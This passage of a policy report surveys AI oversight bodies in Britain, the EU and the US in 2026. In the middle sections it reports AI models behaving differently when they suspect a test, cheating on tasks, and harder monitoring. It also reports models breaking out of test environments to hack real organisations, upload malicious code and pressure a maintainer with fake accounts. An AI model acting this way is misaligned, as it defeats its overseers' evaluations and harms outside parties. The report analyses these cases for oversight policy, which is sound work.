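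Meanwhile, in July 2026, the government issued a policy prohibiting "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly meaning work that could make a germ deadlier or more contagious. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* describes this ban and a plan to replace the recombinant DNA guidelines, which are still in force. NIH (2026) published a draft of the replacement in August. It would also cover natural germs and toxins that might harm people. Low-risk genetic experiments would get less oversight, and one member of a local committee could approve some of them on its behalf. Oversight would therefore depend less on whether someone had altered an organism's genes and more on how dangerous the organism was. NIH held public listening sessions on the plan, but it no longer had the standing panel that could have debated the plan in public.

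### Telling a sound closure from a loss

Before closing an oversight body, a government should ask whether the problem has gone, whether another body can do the work, and whether anyone could rebuild the expertise later.

| Body | Had the problem gone? | Could others do the work? | Could the expertise be rebuilt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Aeronautics Board | Yes; the controls had become much of the problem | Yes; competition set fares and the FAA handled safety | There was little need |
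| Office of Technology Assessment | No | In principle, but they lacked the staff | Slowly |
| Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee | Mostly | Yes, except for public debate | Probably; a successor kept some of it until 2025 |

It can be hard to tell whether a danger has gone or an oversight body is keeping it in check. NIH found out by relaxing its rules gradually. Each time nothing went wrong, it had better evidence that the danger was small than a perfect record under strict containment could have provided, and it could have tightened the rules again if something had. Congress also phased out airline controls over several years, but it ended OTA in a single budget.

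A government would learn less from gradually relaxing its oversight of frontier AI. The standard laboratory bacteria of 1985 were much like those of 1975, but a new AI model may have dangerous abilities that earlier ones lacked. A safe record with older models would be a good reason to stop checking them, but a weaker reason to close the office that tests new ones.

Naming a replacement is much easier than making sure it can do the job. In 2019 the FDA had the legal power to stop a gene therapy trial and was already reviewing the same trials as NIH. In 1995 Packard could point to agencies that studied science, but Congress did not give them OTA's staff or budget. Even the FDA replaced only part of the committee's work. It can hold public meetings of outside advisers on difficult products, but Abrams counted only 15 days of such meetings in 2025, down from 41 in 2024.

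Whether expertise can be rebuilt depends partly on where the experts work. Most members of a committee like NExTRAC have permanent jobs elsewhere, so a later government could call them back fairly quickly. OTA's employees had to find other work and dispersed, even though the law that created the office stayed in force. An AI testing institute would be more like OTA in this respect. Its best staff could move to the companies they had been testing, usually for much higher pay, and a later government would have to outbid those companies to rehire them.

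## Britain's AI Security Institute and the European Union's AI Office

Britain began overseeing frontier AI by hiring people. In April 2023 the government put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models. That November, when it hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Like the Office of Technology Assessment, the institute studies a technology and reports to people who can act on what it finds. The European Union began with a law, the AI Act of 2024, which puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces those duties.

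### Hiring specialists into the civil service

The AI Security Institute took three years to reach its present size, but it was useful much sooner. By February 2024 it had hired leaders from Google DeepMind and Oxford, along with 23 researchers, and had begun testing models before their release, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. By October 2026 it had more than 100 technical specialists, the AI minister told Parliament (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Winter and Bullock are right that full capacity takes years to build, but a government that recruits well can start testing within months.

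The AI Security Institute cannot come close to matching the pay of the frontier developers whose models it tests. It has advertised senior technical posts at up to £145,000, which is generous for a British official, and about half of that is an allowance on top of the normal civil service salary. Even so, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with drawing top technical people into government. One attraction is probably the chance to study unreleased models from several rival companies, which no single company can offer. If so, losing access to models would also make it harder to keep staff.

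Money has been less of a problem. The institute put its budget at £66 million a year in 2025, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million. The same package included a new biosecurity laboratory, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits give the government a reason to stay on good terms with two companies whose products it tests, although they do not go to the institute itself. There is little sign so far that this has softened the institute's findings, several of which have embarrassed both companies.

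The institute's purpose narrowed when it was renamed in February 2025. Ministers wanted it to concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and said it would not work on bias or free speech. They could make this change by announcement because the institute is a research organisation inside a government department and no statute governs it. A later minister could redirect or close it just as easily, and Lewis's figures on American agencies suggest that this is a real weakness.

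### Access that depends on goodwill

The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It relies on agreements, including voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research agreement with Google DeepMind and, since May 2026, a partnership with Microsoft. The companies get free testing by experts in return. The government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* explains that developers use the results to strengthen their safeguards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that testing before release has exposed dozens of vulnerabilities.

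The arrangement nearly broke down in September 2026, when the White House asked the leading American laboratories to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. Narayan described talks with the companies and the US government in New York, and a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted in Scotland. By 12 October the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

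The interruption lasted only seventeen days, but it showed that a foreign government could shut the institute out simply by asking. A British law requiring access would have given the companies a reason to refuse such a request, but it would also have subjected them to conflicting demands from two governments. They might then have released models later in Britain. Before winning the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri still described access as voluntary in November 2026.

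They propose making the institute less dependent on early access by having it help set standards for private firms that check AI systems and do more research on verification. Other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, the institute's free testing software. Both proposals are sensible additions, but they would not replace early access, because the quality of a standard for testing models depends on how well its writers know the newest ones.

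Models that anyone can download are a partial exception, since nobody can withhold them. In July 2026 the institute and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found it less capable at cyber tasks than the leading American models. In another study, the institute found that recent downloadable models performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute that could test only downloadable models would therefore learn about new dangers several months late.

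### The fall of Zero Energy

In December 2026 the institute published a result from its cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks it builds to test whether a model can break in without human help. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute then built harder ranges with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

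Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, compromised Zero Energy in every completed run, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes.

The test was easier than a real attack because the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) is right that the result does not show that a member of the public could use the released version to break into a real company. Still, the result shows how quickly hacking ability is growing, and the institute needed nobody's permission to publish it.

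The institute cannot delay a release because of such a result, so its influence depends on whether others act on its findings. The National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had read part of a letter from the institute to a parliamentary committee. The letter warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, with evidence that this was speeding up development (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). It also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham said he wanted an international agreement through the G20 in 2027.

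### When a model considers that it may be under test

A second December result is more troubling for oversight. Alignment evaluations check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when the institute ran such tests on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

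A test is useful only if it predicts behaviour outside the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests for years because their software detected when the cars were being tested and cut pollution during the test. An AI model could also detect a test and behave differently during it, even if nobody had programmed it to.

The error could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the cases it takes to be real, and never when it considers that it may be being tested. If it considers this in 96 percent of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.4 percent of tests, or about twice in 500 runs. If it considers this in 20 percent of ordinary use, it will misbehave in 8 percent of ordinary use, twenty times the rate in tests. All the figures in this example are invented except the 96 percent.

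A model that raises the possibility of a test does not necessarily act on it, and there is little evidence on this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, which linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43 percent of transcripts. The figure for Opus 5.5, another recent Claude model, was 36 percent. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

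A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and the model cheated in 34 percent of runs. The rate fell to 7 percent when the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference with the previous version, Fable 5.1. The work took a couple of days and covers one artificial task, so it provides little evidence about ordinary use.

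The problem affects some tests much more than others. A model cannot fake breaking into Zero Energy, so success in a test of ability is good evidence even if the model detects that it is being tested. Failure is weaker evidence, because the model may have performed below its ability. A clean result in a test of behaviour is weaker still, and it is the result a regulator would most want to rely on before letting a company release a model.

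More realistic tests would help, but they are hard to build. In April 2026 the institute put an AI agent in a sealed test environment, but the agent still worked out the organisation's name and inferred who was operating it. Another approach is to monitor models in real use, often by having a second model read the first one's reasoning and actions. The institute's pre-release testing suggests this is getting harder too. Oversight bodies will therefore need records of real use and ways to examine a model's internal workings as well as test scores.

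### Tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, several models attacked real people and organisations during testing. The cases that developers and the institute disclosed had quite different causes.

| Tester | How the models reached the internet | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They exploited flaws in a test environment meant to keep them offline | Broke into Hugging Face |
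| Anthropic | A mistake in the setup had left them connected | Entered several outside organisations' systems; one model uploaded malicious code to a public repository |
| AI Security Institute | The testers had deliberately allowed it | Sent malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it |

Only OpenAI's models had to break through a barrier. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, and it concluded in "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026) that the models had discounted evidence that they were not. Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, "An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing", August 2026; The Indian Express, "Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI",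 September 2026).

The British case shows that an oversight body can cause accidents when it tests dangerous abilities, even though testing is hard to abuse, as Winter and Bullock argue. The institute had asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with the model's cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the task that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). According to the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the incident caused no real-world harm, but the institute treated it as serious. It published a report within about a week of identifying the incident, and it no longer routinely allows internet access in such tests.

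In their follow-up investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found the opposite of the Volkswagen problem. Mythos 5 often reasoned, for bad reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. A model that mistakes real situations for tests may behave worse outside the laboratory than its developers expect. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think the situation is simulated. They found similar results in models from other companies.

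### From a request for information to a fine

OpenAI and Anthropic could have refused to answer the British institute's questions about these incidents. They have much less freedom to refuse the AI Office. Under the AI Act, the heaviest duties fall on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train. Their developers must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can do so in several ways:

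1. **Request information.** The Commission can demand documents and answers, and can fine a company that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading ones. It may first hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue.
2. **Evaluate the model.** If the answers are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint outside experts. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by issuing an alert.
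3. **Require changes or restrict the model.** The Commission can require a company to comply with its duties or, if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concerns, to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's availability in Europe, or have the company withdraw or recall it. A company can offer binding commitments instead.
4. **Impose a fine.** The limit is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company sees the preliminary findings and can reply before the Commission decides, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

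The limit would be €600 million for a company with annual sales of €20 billion. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with sales below €500 million.

A developer must tell the Commission when a model crosses the computing threshold, but it does not need approval before releasing the model, as it would under a licensing system. This avoids the delays that critics blame on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but the Commission may have to deal with a model that people in Europe already use.

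### The AI Office's expertise

In 2025 the European Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrators as well as technologists. Only part of the office works on the safety of frontier models, while other units fund research or promote the use of AI. The office therefore probably has far fewer technical staff than the British institute, although the reported totals are similar. It both oversees AI and promotes it, much as the American Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear power. The AI Office has no reactor programme to protect, but the European Commission wants Europe to have successful AI companies.

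The AI Office can make up some of the difference by using outside experts. It put out contracts worth about €9 million for help assessing dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the scientific panel can have up to 60 members. Outside evaluators let a small office take on more cases, but its own staff must still judge the quality of their work. The office can choose experts who do not work for the company under investigation, whereas the FAA relied on Boeing's own employees.

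### The burden on European companies

The AI Act's critics worry more about European businesses than about OpenAI. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including the aircraft maker Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause. They argued that unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex rules made it harder for Europe to compete. The companies had an interest in making this complaint, but it was reasonable, because important deadlines were close and the technical standards the companies needed were late.

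Most of the burden, however, comes from the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or judging whether someone can repay a loan. These rules affect thousands of ordinary businesses and have little to do with frontier models. Few European companies train models large enough to fall under the systemic-risk duties. Mistral is the obvious candidate, and even a modest safety team is a larger share of its budget than of Google's.

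The changes of 2026 roughly follow this distinction. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the main high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as toys. They did not change the date when enforcement against general-purpose models starts. The EU therefore relaxed the rules that burdened the most companies while keeping those aimed at the few that build the most powerful models. A limiter could still fairly object that a law needing such large changes before it fully applied was badly timed, as the Collingridge dilemma would predict.

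### The first cases and the research exemption

Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, recounts a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the summer's incidents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, listed the subjects of the first requests in October: security, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models. Monitoring could produce evidence that does not depend on how a model behaves in a test.

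Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Any proceedings would be the first under the Act's rules for general-purpose models and would start five or six months after the incidents, which is enough time for frontier developers to release several new models.

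The Commission may also lose. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers point out that the incidents happened during tests. The people who spoke to Bloomberg described getting around this by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act gives this approach some support, because it requires developers to deal with systemic risks that may arise from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. It also denies the exemption to tests in "real-world conditions", but the drafters had planned trials in mind, so applying this to a model that got out by accident would be a stretch. The Commission would have a stronger case over any model that was already on the market when it was tested.

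The exemption makes sense for university laboratories, which might otherwise have to file paperwork for every experiment. It is harder to justify for a frontier developer, whose newest model may be most dangerous during testing, when it has few safeguards. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could fine a company over a model that it sells with good protections, but not over a more capable one that escaped from its laboratory a month earlier. Britain's institute cannot impose fines, but it often examines such models before they go on sale, provided the company agrees and the White House does not object.

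## The US executive branch, 2023–2026

Since 2023, two presidents have overseen AI through executive orders, agreements with companies, and statutes written for other purposes. A president can set up such oversight, or remove a predecessor's, within weeks. Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI by September 2026, when the White House shut Britain's institute out simply by asking the companies to exclude it.

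### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, called for standardised evaluations of AI systems. It also used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests. That year the administration founded the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before release.

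President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, which ended the duty to report tests (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*). The institute remained, but its director left in February, and many of its staff were recent hires, who were especially exposed to that year's cuts in the federal workforce. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and gave it a mandate focused on national security and foreign AI. A month later, the AI Action Plan listed many more tasks for it, but only as recommendations.

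CAISI had little money for these tasks. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates CAISI's funding for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million, including $10 million appropriated by Congress and the rest from a loan. The think tank assumes that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, so the whole sum would pay for about 43 and leave nothing for computing. Britain's institute has more than 100 specialists and roughly six times the budget.

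| CAISI's annual funding | Amount |
|---|---|
| Available in fiscal 2026 | About $15 million |
| Think tank's estimate for a minimal CAISI | $26 million |
| Administration's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| Think tank's estimate for all the Action Plan's readiness tasks | $84 million |

The Institute for Progress wants a larger CAISI and consulted organisations whose work is testing models, so its top estimate may be too high. But the administration's own request, which it prepared before Mythos appeared, implies that $15 million was too little.

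Pay is a separate obstacle to recruiting. Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, notes that most federal salaries were capped at $195,200 in 2025, while the median software engineer in the AI industry earned over $500,000. Recruits from industry may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. Mahmood wrote for a think tank that supports Trump, but wanted Congress to establish CAISI in law to protect its mission from later administrations.

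### The scramble after Mythos

The government was poorly prepared when Anthropic revealed its Mythos model in April 2026. The White House hastily formed a group of agencies to respond, according to the Institute for Progress. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the agency that defends critical infrastructure against cyberattacks still could not use the model.

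The think tank blames a lack of capacity, since experts had been warning of such a model for more than a year. That probably explains the surprise, but it doesn't fully explain the lack of access, which depended on Anthropic and its relations with the government. The two were in a dispute over military uses of AI, and Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

### What the June order requires

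The White House then drafted an order on reviewing models before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but postponed, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. According to reports cited in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), Trump had received calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other technology leaders. The draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and some in the industry wanted 14. The order Trump signed on 2 June allows 30 (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

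The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, tells agencies to design a voluntary process:

1. **Set a threshold.** Agencies develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. **Ask.** A developer can find out whether a model it is still building would be covered.
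3. **Give access.** If it is, the developer can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
4. **Choose partners.** The developer and the government work together to select the partners that get the model early.

The 30 days cover only the period before release to trusted partners, so the public might wait longer. But the order imposes no duty on developers, sets no penalty for refusing to take part, and includes no procedure for rejecting a model. It also rules out using the process to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

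The order ends with two standard clauses. One preserves any authority that agencies already have by law, so the ban on licensing limits what officials can build under the order but not what they can do under statutes. Under the other, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company that the government treated unfairly in a review could not sue for a breach of the order.

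### Holding back a release without a licensing law

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its older export-control powers to send Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic switched both models off for everybody. This was the first known use of export controls for such a purpose, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

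Anthropic said the government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards on Fable 5, which were meant to limit its use for finding software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and had received no detailed written explanation. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed research on the model and found that it posed no danger beyond those of other available models. The government partly relented after two weeks, letting a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5, the more powerful model, while Fable 5 stayed offline (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

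At the administration's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 customers, whom the administration had approved. OpenAI said this should not become the normal way to release a model. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that officials were choosing who got access company by company: "No law. No process. No oversight."

The government can therefore delay a release in practice, at least for a few weeks. The review is voluntary, but a developer considering a refusal knows what happened to Anthropic. The government's chances in court are less clear. Export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, but a Claude user receives the model's answers, not the model itself. A Harvard Law Review blog essay points out that the letter targeted the models rather than particular answers, and that the Commerce Department's own export office has said that potential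 access is not a release. The department might have had a stronger case if it had added the models to its list of controlled items.

A lawsuit would have been a poor remedy because Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual judicial review of agencies, and Anthropic would have lost sales while it waited. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government had not published the directive. This made it hard for outsiders to judge whether the decision was sound. Winter and Bullock had warned that an unprepared government might act crudely in this way. The government had the authority to stop a model but gave the public little sign that it had the expertise to decide which one to stop.

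### The reviews at the Commerce Department

The order had put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security in charge of designing the reviews and given Commerce only a consulting role. The details were still unsettled in late July. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, listed open questions about how a review would work, which models it would cover, and whether the process was truly voluntary.

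Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026) reports that by October the Commerce Department was managing the reviews and had used them for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This makes sense, because CAISI already had testing agreements with the main developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes those agreements as covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, whereas the order's own tests cover only cyber abilities.

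The arrangement also brings the people who understand a model closer to those who can stop it, because CAISI's testers and the export control office are in the same department. But the Commerce Department's main job is to help American business, so its reviews could suffer from the same conflict of interest that troubled the Atomic Energy Commission. Its officials might approve an American model too readily, or favour one American company over another.

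### The accord of September 2026

After the summer's hacking incidents, Trump chose an agreement with companies instead of new rules. On 29 September, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the term he had ordered the government to use for AI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

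*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, including whether they enter systems without permission. A separate internal team, and then an outside auditor, should check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems they reveal. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

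This is a sensible design, and banks use something similar. The third and fourth layers are the most valuable because they let bad news bypass the managers who want to release a product. The need for this was clear on the day of the signing, when the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from their own staff months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

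Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. The accord's text allows that laws might eventually follow. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force to carry this work forward (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, during Trump's first term. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon, Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025.

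The force adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. It asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Michael is to build a system through which companies warn the government early about breaches, hacks and ways around their safeguards. The force's leaders told the companies that they would not tolerate late reports. But the force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. It is therefore unclear what penalty a company would face for reporting late, though the Commerce Department could presumably send another letter.

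Curi describes a divided administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, have quietly encouraged some oversight, including the model reviews. Sacks and Michael worry that regulation will slow development or protect the leading companies from competition. Both sceptics can influence what the government will learn, since Michael is designing the reporting system and Sacks was co-leading the science council in June. Other sceptics would find it hard to dismiss a serious danger reported by a council that a sceptic helped lead, though a reassuring report from it would carry less weight.

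### Deadlines for audits

The accord contained no dates, but on 3 December the companies and the task force agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives them.

| What each company should have | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A team of its own that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| An outside auditor under contract | 31 December 2026 |
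| A published plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Basic internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| If possible, a first meeting of independent directors to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The companies have to hire auditors within four weeks, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The board committee could therefore hold its planned January meeting before any audit is finished. The commitment is also only to "aim" for that meeting. According to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), the whole accord is nonbinding. The dates are still useful because they are public and apply to all six companies, so a company that misses one will be easy to identify.

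### Whether securities law gives the audits force

Kupor and other administration officials argue that outside audits and reports to boards have severe consequences under securities law, comparable to those of ordinary government oversight.

The argument is roughly that an auditor's report gives directors a personal reason to fix faulty controls on a model. A company that sells shares to the public may not mislead investors about anything important. Suppose an auditor tells the board that a model's controls do not work, and the company keeps telling investors that they do. If the model then causes a disaster and the share price falls, shareholders can sue and the SEC can bring a case. The directors could not plead ignorance, because they had the auditor's report.

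This is a real incentive, and it would not need a new agency. But it has several gaps:

- **It protects investors.** A company can usually satisfy securities law by disclosing a danger, without reducing it. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus already warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Having said so, Anthropic would be hard to sue for hiding them.
- **It works after the damage.** Shareholders sue when they have lost money. The prospect may deter a careless board, but nobody can use it to stop a particular release.
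- **It fits some signatories better than others.** Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have listed shares. In September Anthropic was still preparing to list, and OpenAI had just postponed its own listing. Fraud rules also cover private share sales, but private companies have to disclose much less.
- **It may discourage thorough audits.** A damning report creates legal risk for the board that receives it. A company that chooses its own auditor and decides what to ask has a reason to keep the questions narrow.

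Financial audits have long had the last problem. After the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor had approved misleading accounts, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect and discipline auditors. Listed companies must also have their accounts audited every year, to a common standard. No such law backs the accord. Its auditors also differ from the independent verification organizations that Ball and others propose, which would need government approval and could lose it for poor work.

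### An industry self-regulatory organization

The companies' promise to meet and set standards could lead to a self-regulatory organization, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, expects Clayton to let the six companies set one up. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Nguyen compares such a body to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. Clayton oversaw FINRA while running the SEC.

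Such a body would have advantages over CAISI. It could pay industry salaries, and its staff would know the newest models. It could also help with the problem Fudenberg and Koh describe, in which companies race because they cannot see what their rivals are doing.

Nguyen thinks nobody will trust six companies to define safety and judge themselves by that definition. Left alone, the companies would probably measure only a few things, such as dangerous abilities and whether a model stays under control. Nguyen would therefore add members from hospitals, banks, government laboratories and public-interest groups. If the companies rejected their advice, these members could say so publicly or appeal to a government overseer. A national laboratory would help choose which security risks to measure, and Britain's institute could take part.

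These changes would help with legitimacy, but FINRA's strength comes mainly from the law. Nearly all American brokers who deal with the public must belong to it. It can fine them or expel them from the business, and the SEC approves its rules and hears appeals. An AI company that disliked a voluntary body's rules could leave and keep selling its models. Antitrust law is another difficulty, because an agreement among rivals to slow down might look like an illegal cartel unless Congress protected it. The danger Stigler described also applies, since six large companies could write standards that suit themselves and are hard to meet for new competitors or for companies that let anyone download their models.

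Nguyen thinks the task force is supposed to consider whether self-regulation needs support from new laws. If it does, a government overseer would still need officials who can tell good standards from merely convenient ones.

### What an order cannot provide

Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months. A new president could revoke Trump's as easily in January 2029, or Trump could revoke it sooner. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) is right that the order builds significant machinery, such as the classified tests, but a later president could stop using it without anyone's consent.

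Relying on executive action has drawbacks besides the risk of closure. An executive order can direct officials, but it usually cannot put new duties on companies unless an existing statute allows it. It also cannot appropriate money, so the June order depends on whatever Congress provides. A specialist deciding whether to give up a far higher salary to join CAISI also has to consider that the next Commerce Secretary could change its mission, as Lutnick did.

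A body of this kind is also poorly placed to resist the president. In 2026 the administration was fighting Anthropic in court and attacking it in public while also deciding when it could sell its best models. Officials may have acted purely on the evidence about Fable 5, but nobody outside the administration could check, and Anthropic had no independent body to appeal to. Future presidents could use the same powers against a company they disliked, a misuse feared by those who want to limit AI oversight institutions.

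Kupor defends the flexible approach by arguing that rigid legislation would soon be obsolete and have unintended consequences. His argument has some merit. Officials lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 in less than three weeks, which they could not have done if Congress had written them into a statute. Collingridge also advised governments to prefer decisions they can reverse.

But the argument applies to technical rules much more than to institutions. A law could establish CAISI, guarantee it access to new models and give companies a right of appeal, while leaving the tests and thresholds to its staff. Bills in Congress would do some of this. CAISI would still not be secure, because Congress could stop funding it, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment.

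## Congress and the states, 2025–2026

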